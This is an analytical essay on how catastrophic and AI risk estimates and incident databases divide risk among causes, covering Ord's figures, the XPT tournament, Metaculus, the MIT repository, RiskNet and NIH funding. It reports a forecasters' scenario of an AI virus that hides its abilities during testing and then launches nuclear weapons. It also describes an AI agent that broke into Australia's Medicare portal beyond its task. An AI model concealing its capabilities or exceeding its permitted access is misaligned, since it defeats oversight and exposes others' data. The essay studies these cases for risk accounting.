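A few researchers have estimated the chance of each major threat to humanity's future. The best-known figures come from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse from which people never recover or a dystopia they can't escape. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) discusses most of the separate figures behind the total.

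| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
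| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7 |

Ord explained his 10 per cent figure for AI in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He multiplied two estimates: about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that humanity loses control of its future.

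The rows add up to 19 per cent, which is more than the total. Part of the difference arises because a simple sum counts a century twice if two catastrophes are on course to happen in it. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 17.8 per cent. Rounding could easily explain the rest, since Ord says that each estimate could be three times too high or too low. AI therefore accounts for 60 per cent of Ord's total but 53 per cent of the sum of the rows. If the AI estimate were three times too high, the corrected figure would only equal the one for engineered pandemics.

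The rows also classify risks by different criteria. "Engineered pandemics" names a weapon, and Ord includes pandemics caused by accidents in research laboratories, by military programmes and by cults that want to kill everyone. "Unaligned AI" instead names a fault in a system. If a cult used an obedient AI model to design a pathogen, the result would clearly count as an engineered pandemic, but less clearly as unaligned AI.

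### What "unaligned AI" covers

Ord's table has no other row for AI. Aird lists five kinds of AI catastrophe that the one row may or may not include:

- A system isn't even trying to do what its operators want, and may scheme to seize power.
- A system is trying to do what its operators want but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- A system faithfully serves its operators, who are malicious or hungry for power.
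- A system pursues what humanity thinks it values, which differs from what people really value or ought to value.
- A system that isn't an agent destabilises the world as a by-product of its normal use, for example by upsetting nuclear strategy.

The first is misalignment in the usual sense, the third is misuse and the last is structural risk. Ord writes mostly about misalignment but also mentions "other threats", including a gradual shift to a future that AI controls and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems.

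Aird can't tell whether Ord's 10 per cent covers all five kinds of catastrophe, leaves out some that are substantial but that Ord did not estimate, or leaves out some because Ord thinks they are negligible. One reason to doubt the last reading is that Ord's table also includes a risk of one in a billion, and Aird imagines that Ord would rate the other AI problems higher than that.

If the 10 per cent covers only the first kind, and the other four add an assumed 5 percentage points not counted elsewhere in the table, AI risk would be 15 per cent and the total would be nearly 22 per cent. AI's share would rise from 60 to 69 per cent. But some of those 5 points might already be in other rows. For instance, Ord includes dystopian scenarios among the "other human-made risks", and a slow slide into AI control could end in dystopia.

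In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers about how existential risk from AI divides among several scenarios, and the answers varied widely. Such a survey needs a rule for scenarios that overlap. A war that starts because a government misuses AI would fit under both war and misuse, so without a rule, two respondents who expect the same war could give different answers.

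### Great-power war has no row

Ord treats war between great powers as a risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of catastrophe mainly by making other risks worse. A war between the United States and China might not destroy civilisation, but either side might rush out an unsafe AI system or build new biological weapons to win. According to Wiblin and colleagues, Ord thinks that such wars effectively pose more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. Great-power war does not appear in the table, even though this figure is over ten times the one for nuclear war and a hundred times the one for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks.

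Adding a row for great-power war to the table would count the same danger twice, because the rows for AI and pandemics already include the harm that a war does through them. An attributable fraction suits a risk factor better. If the total risk would fall by one percentage point without great-power war, such wars account for 6 per cent of the total, a share that overlaps with those of other causes.

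A reader who ranked threats by row would find war only under nuclear war, at 0.1 per cent, and would miss at least nine-tenths of war's contribution to existential risk. Diplomats could reduce that missing part without knowing anything about AI or pathogens.

Some forecasters also think that war would make AI more dangerous. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a study of people worried about AI. A declared war between two superpowers by 2030, lasting at least a year, was among the events that would most change their estimate of AI risk. Karger suggests that they may expect such a war to speed up investment in AI, and adds that this could in turn raise the risk from biology.

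The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) listed war separately among possible precursors of catastrophe. Four forecasters put the chance of a third world war at 10, 10, 12 and 40 per cent, which the group combined into 15 per cent using a geometric mean. More than one of the listed events could happen, and according to a comment in the list, their probabilities add up to an expected value of about 1. An expected total of 1 doesn't make it certain that any of them will happen. With twenty independent events at 5 per cent each, for example, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. Another comment warns that Bayesian reasoning "breaks down when your categories are imperfect".

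### The 2022 tournament

Ord's table contains one person's estimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, collected estimates from 169 people. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts, mostly on particular threats. They worked alone at first, then in teams whose members tried to persuade one another.

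Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Biological | 1.8% | 0.012% |
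| Non-anthropogenic (not caused by people) | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these rows | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total from any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

Whether AI or nuclear weapons rank higher depends on how severe the event has to be. The estimated risk of catastrophe is almost twice as high for nuclear weapons as for AI, but the estimated risk of extinction is about five times as high for AI as for nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that people in remote places could survive a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions, but might not be safe from a hostile AI system.

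It also depends on who answers. The median AI expert gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, while the corresponding expert figure for nuclear weapons was 8 per cent. People who think a threat is serious may be more likely to become experts on it, so these figures don't show that the superforecasters had the order wrong. (Even the superforecasters, when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, gave AI the largest share.)

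Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The five AI experts who did this best gave AI a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. That could mean better forecasters worry less, or only that people with moderate views find it easier to guess what others think. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, but those questions covered short-term matters such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks.

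### Why the rows don't add up to the total

The superforecasters' total for catastrophe is 1.07 percentage points higher than the sum of the four causes, and their total for extinction is more than double the corresponding sum. The forecasters' estimates for other causes, such as climate change, may explain part of these gaps, but the way the institute compiled the figures could produce the same gaps.

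The institute asked about the total in a separate question instead of adding up the estimates for each cause. It also left the biological questions out of the main tournament because its funders worried that public discussion could spread dangerous information. Most participants answered those questions once, in a survey after the tournament, without the months of debate that went into the nuclear and AI forecasts. The 1.8 per cent is the sum of two medians, 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens and 1 per cent for natural ones.

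Medians also need not add up, even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Take three invented forecasters who consider only two causes and assume that the two never overlap:

| Forecaster | Nuclear | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 8% | 9% |
| Second | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Third | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 9% |

The figures in each forecaster's row add up, but the medians for nuclear and AI sum to 4 per cent, while the median total is 9 per cent. No third cause explains the 5-point gap. Means would have added up, at 4 per cent for nuclear, 3.7 for AI and 7.7 in total. The institute had reasons to prefer medians, which are less affected by a few extreme answers, but dividing one median by another doesn't give a cause's true share of the risk.

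The same example shows why a total above the sum doesn't rule out double counting. If forecasters counted some catastrophes under two causes, that would inflate the sum, but using medians could lower it by more.

### When an AI system starts a nuclear war

Whether the rows overlap depends on the wording of the questions. The tournament's nuclear question covered incidents that would be "the cause of death" for more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, including deaths from a nuclear winter. Under its but-for test, nuclear weapons were a cause if the event would have been extremely unlikely without their "substantial involvement" in the year before it. They did not count as a cause if they could have failed without making the event much less likely.

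This test applies regardless of who or what launched the weapons, so a nuclear war started by an AI system would meet it as easily as one started by a president.

The AI question on extinction asked whether AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The verb "cause" covers indirect routes as well as direct killing, and the forecasters read it that way. In the rationales summarising their arguments, teams included nuclear and biological weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

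One team imagined a military programme that develops a computer virus to take over an enemy's control systems and launch nuclear weapons. The virus passes its test, hides how much it has learned and then launches a real attack on 1 May, using the day's military parades as cover. Under the tournament's test, this is a nuclear catastrophe because the deaths would not have happened if the missiles had failed, and also an AI catastrophe because nobody would have launched the missiles if the virus had failed. The scenario would count once towards the total and once in each of the nuclear and AI rows.

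Other teams described less dramatic routes. One thought that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, making nuclear war more likely. Another pointed out that armed forces want to respond faster to a suspected attack and may therefore give AI a larger part in the decision. Several teams mentioned new pathogens that AI might help create or release. In their rationales, the teams treated all of these as AI risks, but someone asked only about nuclear war or pandemics could reasonably have included them there.

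Some forecasters thought such overlaps would be small. One argued that nobody has a reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, since faster decisions would add danger without benefit. Another said that AI might make a nuclear first strike less likely, or make little difference either way. But the institute did not ask anyone to estimate the chance that AI would cause a nuclear war, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

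The one-year limit in the nuclear rules also works as a precedence rule, because it excludes earlier causes. Under the same limit for AI, if a terrorist released a pathogen in 2043 that an AI system had designed in 2040, the resulting deaths might not count as an AI catastrophe. Deaths caused by a race between AI companies that ended several years earlier would not count either.

Hundreds of AI researchers have signed a statement that mentions the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, which quotes the statement, describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI. The tournament's forecasters saw more overlap between these dangers than the statement suggests. They thought nuclear weapons and pathogens were among the main ways AI might kill large numbers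 of people.

### How much nuclear risk would have to move

Suppose an analyst assigns each catastrophe to one cause and gives AI precedence over nuclear weapons. The resulting estimates depend on how much of the 4 per cent nuclear risk comes from wars that AI starts, and on whether the superforecasters had already included those wars in their 2.13 per cent for AI. The shares in the first column are assumptions, and the calculation treats the medians as if they were one person's estimates.

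| Assumed portion of nuclear risk that AI starts | Nuclear after the move | AI, if forecasters had left these wars out | AI, if forecasters had already included them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00% | 2.13% | 2.13% |
| 10% | 3.60% | 2.53% | 2.13% |
| 25% | 3.00% | 3.13% | 2.13% |
| 50% | 2.00% | 4.13% | 2.13% |

If forecasters had left these wars out of the AI figure, AI overtakes nuclear weapons once the assumed portion passes about 23 per cent. With f for the portion, the two are equal when

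4 − 4f = 2.13 + 4f, so f = 1.87 / 8 = 0.234.

If forecasters had already counted AI-caused nuclear wars under both headings, assigning them to AI only lowers the nuclear figure, and they would have to make up more than 47 per cent of the nuclear risk for AI to rank higher. That is hard to believe, because the overlap would be 1.87 percentage points, and nearly nine-tenths of all the AI risk would have to come from nuclear war.

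A share of 23 per cent is less obviously unreasonable for a forecast that runs to 2100, because AI is already used in many military systems and may have a much larger role in them by the second half of the century. For earlier dates, the required share is higher. The superforecasters put the risk by 2050 at 1.83 per cent for nuclear weapons and 0.73 per cent for AI, so AI would need to start 30 per cent of the nuclear catastrophes for the two risks to be equal. For 2030, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.01 per cent, and the required share is 49 per cent.

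Some of the risk from engineered pathogens could also be counted under AI, since an AI-assisted epidemic could be classed as either an AI risk or a biological one. If all of the 0.8 per cent for engineered pathogens were moved to AI, and the AI figure didn't already include any of it, the AI figure would rise to 2.93 per cent. Moving just 13 per cent of the nuclear risk to AI would then be enough to put AI first. But moving all the pathogen risk is an extreme assumption, since people could make some engineered pathogens without AI.

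Giving nuclear weapons precedence over AI could reverse the ranking for extinction, where the estimates are 0.38 per cent for AI and 0.074 per cent for nuclear weapons. The two would be equal if 40 per cent of the AI extinctions happened through nuclear war and were not already in the nuclear figure. A reversal seems less likely here than for catastrophe. Several teams stressed how hard it would be to kill people in remote areas, and an AI system that managed it would probably need more than nuclear weapons.

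### Asking for the share directly

In the *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, forecasters predict what would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred, so their answers are shares of the total risk. By June 2026, 468 forecasters had put the chance that such a catastrophe would be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode" at 25 per cent. In an older copy of a matching question about nuclear war, 272 forecasters put the chance at 22 per cent.

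"Due to" is looser than the but-for test in the XPT. If an AI system started a nuclear war, a forecaster who went by the titles could answer yes to both questions, or could pick whichever cause seemed more important. The phrase "failure-mode" is also unclear about misuse. If terrorists used an AI model to make a pathogen and the model did exactly what they asked, forecasters could disagree about whether the AI had failed. Those who thought it hadn't would leave misuse out of the AI share, while others would include it.

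At one point the shares in the series added up to 105 per cent, even without the separate question on bioengineered diseases. Forecasters gave AI 34 per cent, nuclear war 30, other causes 21, natural pandemics 11, climate change and geoengineering 6, and nanotechnology 3. They may have counted one catastrophe under two causes, or different groups may have answered different questions without anyone checking that the answers were consistent. The second explanation is probably enough to account for an excess of this size.

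A change in the AI share is also hard to interpret. An earlier reading on Metaculus, from 380 forecasters, was 36.9 per cent, so the share has fallen by about a third. The share can fall without forecasters becoming less worried about AI, because it also depends on how they rate other risks. If they put AI at 3 per cent and everything else at 6, AI's share is a third. If they then raise everything else to 9 and keep AI at 3, its share falls to a quarter. The forecasters may also have changed their minds about AI, or new ones may have joined. Opinion varied widely in the earlier reading, from 15 to 75 per cent.

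### AI estimates that describe different events

Hadshar compares the XPT's AI forecasts with estimates from a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, a report by Joe Carlsmith, and a Metaculus question on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The numbers range from about 2 to 14 per cent, but only the two XPT forecasts describe the same event.

| Estimate | What has to happen | By | Probability |
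|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Metaculus | An AI failure mode reduces the population by over 10% | 2100 | 3.99% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Superintelligent AI kills a billion people | 2100 | 5% |
| XPT AI experts | The same as for the superforecasters | 2100 | 12% |
| Carlsmith | AI systems seek power in unintended ways, with damage of perhaps over $1 trillion | 2070 | 14% |

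Carlsmith's figure is the highest and has the earliest date, but a trillion dollars of damage is a much lower bar than the deaths of 800 million people. His definition is narrower in one way, because the systems must seek power as a result of problems with their objectives. It might include a nuclear war started by the virus but would exclude one started by a general using an obedient AI system, whereas the XPT's forecasters could count both.

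Carlsmith reached the figure by multiplying four probabilities: 65 per cent that people can build the relevant systems, 80 per cent that they have strong incentives to do so, 40 per cent that safe versions are much harder to build, and 65 per cent that some systems then seek power on this scale. The product is 13.5 per cent. This method at least shows which causes must be present, whereas a forecaster who gives a single number for "AI" may not have decided which causes it requires.

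People in the AI industry often quote such single numbers as their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people mean extinction by "doom" and others include lesser disasters. The two meanings can produce very different estimates. The XPT's superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more than five times as likely as extinction caused by AI, and the AI experts thought it was four times as likely.

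The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* investigated why people disagree so much about AI, using 22 participants, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, a more than 160-fold difference. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that many participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

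The two groups' estimates were much closer on a broader question about the next 1,000 years. It covered extinction through AI and any case in which misuse or misalignment cut the population by at least half and greatly reduced human wellbeing. The concerned group gave this a 40 per cent chance and the sceptics 30 per cent. Because the question grouped misuse and misalignment together, nobody had to decide which should take precedence in a case that involved both.

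Karger thinks the groups disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous. That fits the numbers, but the new question changed the definition as well as the deadline. To separate the two effects, the institute would have to ask the same people about the broader set of outcomes by 2100 and the narrower set over 1,000 years.

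## How risk databases label AI incidents and published risks

Researchers have compiled databases of AI risks described in publications and of AI incidents that have occurred. It is easy to calculate the percentage of entries with each label, and to mistake that percentage for the category's share of the total danger.

### 1,725 published risks

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) found 74 documents that classify AI risks, including TASRA and the overviews by Chin and by Hendrycks and colleagues. They extracted 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk and sorted them with two taxonomies, one for causes and one for domains. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the database.

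The causal taxonomy has three dimensions, and coders give each risk one value on each.

| Dimension | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent: whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

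The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm. Its seven domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, one of which covers races between developers or states.

The two taxonomies give coders different instructions for a risk that fits several values. In the causal taxonomy, the coder chooses "other", so a risk that needs both a careless person and a faulty system counts toward neither the human share nor the AI share. But "other" also covers risks whose source is vague, so the 20 per cent of risks coded that way doesn't measure how many have both causes. Counting every cause a risk mentions would raise the human share from 38 to 58 per cent and the AI share from 42 to 62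 per cent if all of those risks involved both, and would leave the shares unchanged if none did.

In the domain taxonomy, the coder picks the single most relevant category, even though Slattery and colleagues say that many risks span several. Their example is AI-generated disinformation, which could come under misinformation or malicious actors. A deliberate lie would usually go under malicious actors, because the subdomain for false information covers only what AI systems produce inadvertently. Intent also takes precedence over technical failure for autonomous weapons, which Slattery and colleagues treat mainly as a matter of deliberate human decisions, although they note that such weapons can malfunction.

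Coders also follow the original document's wording and avoid inferring causes. Suppose one paper warns that "AI systems will reject qualified women" and another that "employers will train hiring systems on biased records". A coder could attribute the first risk to AI and the second to humans, although both papers describe the same problem.

Three people shared the coding, with one person coding each risk and discussing it with the team where necessary, so there is no figure for how often two coders would have agreed. Slattery and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. They report 91 per cent agreement only for an earlier stage, deciding which documents to include.

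These shares would not be probabilities even if every risk were coded correctly. If one paper lists "AI takeover" as a single risk and another divides online fraud into nine kinds, the database gains one risk caused by AI and nine caused by humans. The shares can also change because people have published more. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 version added nine documents and about 200 risk categories.

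Slattery and colleagues say they could not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. They still suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans with training requirements and those attributed to AI with technical standards. The database could help a regulator find examples of both, but a category's 42 per cent share of descriptions does not justify giving it 42 per cent of a budget.

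### Databases of incidents

Incident databases contain events that happened. The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public and from experts, and applies several taxonomies to the same incidents. The CSET taxonomy covers harms, while the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers what the system was for, how it worked and what probably went wrong technically. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that 214 incidents had CSET labels.

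MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses an LLM to label the same reports. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes how the model summarises the incident, identifies the harms and assigns a domain, a subdomain and causes, then rates the severity of each harm in a separate step. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news.

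| Database | Who or what assigns labels | Several labels per incident? | How totals appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People for the CSET and failure taxonomies, an LLM for MIT's | Yes, across taxonomies | Lists that readers can filter by label |
| MIT tracker | An LLM | One for each taxonomy or causal dimension | Pie charts, bar charts and timelines |
| OECD monitor | Software | Yes, for example several types of harm | Numbers of incidents over time |

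The labelling rule matters more in some displays than in others. A list filtered for privacy incidents can include one that also involves fraud, whichever category ranks higher. The slices of a pie chart have to add up to 100 per cent, so that incident can appear in only one slice, and the rule decides which.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* classifies about half of reported incidents as intentional, compared with 35 per cent of published risks. It classifies only 2 per cent of incidents as occurring before deployment, compared with 13 per cent of published risks. The largest domain of incidents is malicious actors, and most incidents in it are frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. People report incidents voluntarily, and a scam with a victim is easier to notice than a fault that developers fix before release, so these figures don't show that researchers worry too little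 about fraud.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline* shows that fraud made up a growing share of incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. The share of capability and robustness failures could have fallen because other kinds of incident became more common, even if AI systems failed just as often.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot in which MIT's team tested its labels. Two reviewers independently labelled 10 incidents and then agreed on a final label for each. Several of the eight LLMs tested matched the final labels on domain and cause at least as often as the reviewers had originally matched each other. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since a label that two people have discussed should contain fewer slips than one person's first answer. With only 10 incidents,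 one different answer also changes domain agreement by 10 percentage points.

The reviewers often disagreed when rating severity and risk. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the risk level, so the team rewrote the instructions.

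The tracker's published figures for risk level have also changed. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, rated 3 per cent of incidents "unacceptable" and 35 per cent "high risk", compared with 5 and 26 per cent in the overview. The difference could come from new incidents, a new model or new instructions. Labelling the same incidents with both versions would show how much of it comes from changes in labelling, as dual coding did for death certificates.

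### RiskNet

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection for *RiskNet*, using keyword searches and an LLM to reduce about 683 million records, mostly news articles, to 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents. About two-thirds of the reports came from one licensed collection of Chinese news. Software then grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents, about 30 per cent of which had only one report.

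Grouping reports requires a rule for what counts as the same incident. If report A resembles B and B resembles C, a loose rule puts all three together. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, one group contained more than 260,000 reports. They switched to a strict rule, which adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there. In a test on 351 known incidents, the strict rule produced 476 groups, or 36 per cent too many. If the whole collection had the same error rate, its 54,386 groups would represent about 40,000 real incidents.

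Each RiskNet incident can have several labels from a version of MIT's domain taxonomy with 7 domains and 25 subdomains. But it gets only one of eight causal tags, which combine human or AI, intentional or unintentional, and before or after deployment. No tag covers mixed causes. In the invented pandemic, for example, a coder could use domain labels for both the malicious attack and the failed safeguards, but would have to attribute the incident to either humans or AI. Zhang and colleagues mention detailed guidelines for coders but don't give a rule for such cases.

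An LLM proposed labels for 2,285 incidents to be used as training and test examples. Two experts then reviewed each incident independently, and a third resolved disagreements. Agreement between the first two was 0.74 on the same kind of scale as before, which is good, but starting from the same suggested labels may have raised it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on four-fifths of these incidents, tested it on the rest and used it to label the entire collection.

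| Label | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| Human or AI | 80% |
| Intentional or unintentional | 78% |
| Before or after deployment | 94% |
| Domains | 84% of yes-or-no decisions |
| Subdomains | 93% of yes-or-no decisions |

An incident's causal tag is correct only if all three of its parts are correct. If errors in the parts were independent, about 59 per cent of incidents would have a correct tag (0.80 × 0.78 × 0.94). The true figure could be between 52 and 78 per cent, depending on how the errors overlap.

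Accuracy overstates how well the model labels subdomains. The model makes 25 yes-or-no decisions about each incident, and the right answer to most of them is no. If every incident had one correct subdomain, a model that always answered no would score 96 per cent without identifying any of them. The F1 score is a better measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. Across all labels, it was 0.67 for domains and 0.58 for subdomains.

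RiskNet's most common subdomains are lack of capability or robustness (19.8 per cent); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.2 per cent); and fraud and manipulation (11.8 per cent). It isn't clear whether these are shares of incidents or of labels. If they are shares of labels and the average incident has 1.5 labels, almost 30 per cent of incidents involved a lack of capability or robustness. Zhang and colleagues don't publish a table of which labels occur together, so readers can't tell, for example, how often a technical failure made a cyberattack possible.

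### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal OpenAI system that lacked the safeguards typical of the company's public models and had the task of researching medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

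OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to be involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

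The incident required both the agent's decision to break in and the weakness in the portal. It may also have required OpenAI's decision to run the agent without the usual safeguards, if those safeguards would have stopped the agent. Because the incident had more than one cause, its label depends on which question the coder asks first.

| First question | Possible answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent | AI |
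| Who acted? | The people who ran it without the usual safeguards | Human |
| Did a person intend the break-in? | Apparently not | Unintentional |
| What failed? | The agent's respect for the limits of its task | Misalignment |
| What failed? | The portal's defences | Ordinary computer security |
| What was the harm? | Someone else's non-public data was exposed | Privacy and security |

A last-event rule favours the first answer because the break-in came after the decisions about safeguards. The label would then leave out OpenAI's staff, much as the crash survey left out worn brakes.

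Coders can label the same incident differently depending on whose intent they consider. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for an AI agent's unauthorised access to government websites "during internal training and evaluation". Nothing in the public account suggests that anyone at the company wanted the agent to do this. But under MIT's definition, an outcome is intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and the goal can belong to an AI system. A coder who thinks the agent broke in to get the data could therefore choose "AI, intentional", while one who considers only the staff could choose "human, unintentional".

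The domain is just as hard to choose. MIT's subdomain for cyberattacks comes under "malicious actors and misuse", but no malicious person appears in this case. The subdomain for AI pursuing its own goals fits the agent's behaviour better. If a coder files every break-in under cyberattacks, a chart of domains will show break-ins by misaligned agents as misuse by people.

The timing is also debatable. Slattery and colleagues count a product as deployed once end users, and not just developers, are using it. By that definition, the breach happened before deployment and belongs with the 2 per cent of incidents in that group. Yet the agent was already acting on other people's computers, so it would be wrong to infer from "before deployment" that the system was still safely inside the laboratory.

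If a database only includes events that caused harm, the breach might not qualify. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines incidents as events in which the use of agents directly or indirectly causes harm. A coder could count the exposed data and the cost of the investigation as harm, or could call the breach a near miss because no patient seems to have suffered. The number of incidents is also uncertain. The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026) reported that the breach might have affected other government systems, which a database could count as separate incidents or as part of one.

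### Better records and their costs

The simplest improvement is to allow several labels. The coder could then label the Medicare breach as both misalignment and a privacy and security incident, and record both the agent and the company's staff as causes. MIT's team has proposed scoring how relevant each of the seven domains is to an incident instead of choosing one. That would preserve more information, but anyone counting incidents would still need a cut-off. If the Medicare breach scored 4 out of 10 for privacy, it would count as a privacy incident with a cut-off of 3 but not with a cut-off of 5.

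More labels also mean more chances to make a mistake. RiskNet's model was right on 84 per cent of its decisions about domains. If its errors were independent, it would get all seven decisions right for only about 31 per cent of incidents. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so the real figure may well be higher, but a full set of labels is still much less reliable than any one of them. The single causal tag has the same problem, since any of its three parts can be wrong. Coders can reduce errors by using a few broad labels, but they lose detail.

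Recording the order of events would let analysts later apply whichever precedence rule they needed. For the Medicare breach, a short record would list the decision to run the agent without the usual safeguards, the failed attempt elsewhere, the break-in, the discovery in August and the late warning. An analyst studying prevention could start with the first entry, and one studying how companies report incidents could start with the last.

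A record like this takes more evidence than most news stories contain. The detailed timeline of the breach appeared on 1 December, more than five months after the event, and drew on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. RiskNet has fields for the cause, course and result of each event, but its model assigns labels based on at most five news reports. Aviation investigators collect extensive data on accidents and near misses and use a formal system to classify the human factors. Incident databases can't do that for tens of thousands of cases, so detailed timelines make most sense for serious incidents that somebody has investigated.

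Overlap tables take less work to produce, because a database that allows several labels per incident already has the data. Suppose that 50 of 100 incidents involve a malicious actor and 40 involve a system failure. If an analyst gives malicious actors precedence, anywhere from 0 to 40 incidents could remain under system failure. If the publisher also reports that 15 incidents involve both, readers can work out that 25 remain. They can also apply the opposite rule, which leaves 35 incidents under malicious actors.

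The tables become unwieldy as the number of labels grows. Seven domains make 21 pairs, while 24 subdomains make 276, many of which would contain too few incidents to be useful. Pairs also don't fully capture cases with three causes. A publisher could print the table for the main domains and release the labels for each incident as a file, so others could count the rest. Zhang and colleagues have already released their 2,285 test and training incidents, which is enough for a first overlap table with expert-checked labels.

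## Whether risk shares steer safety funding

For the hundred invented catastrophes, an analyst whose precedence rule puts misuse first attributes 55 per cent of the risk to misuse, while one whose rule puts it last attributes 15 per cent. A government that read the higher figure might spend more on stopping terrorists. The rule affects funding only if it changes the share, the new share changes people's priorities, and whoever controls the budget acts on those priorities.

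Dual coding of death certificates shows that a rule can change a share, but not how anyone used the new figures. The US laws on maternal health followed years of inflated death counts, but campaigners had other good arguments for the laws. Medical research and foreign aid offer better evidence on funding, because funders publish their spending by disease and researchers estimate the harm each disease causes.

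### Medical research and the burden of disease

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's medical research agency. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, compared its spending on 46 diseases with the burden of each disease in the United States. They measured burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, with a discount for milder illness. For 2019, the line that best fitted the data was

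ln(funding) = constant + 0.546 × ln(burden).

A disease with twice the burden of another got about 46 per cent more money on average (2^0.546 = 1.46). Burden explained 29 per cent of the variation in funding between diseases. Funding in 2008 explained 88 per cent on its own, and adding burden and the cost of medical care raised this only to 89 per cent.

| Disease | Share of US burden, 2019 | NIH funding, 2019 | Change in share of burden since 2008 | Change in funding since 2008, after inflation |
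|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | 0.4% | $3,037m | −40% | −19% |
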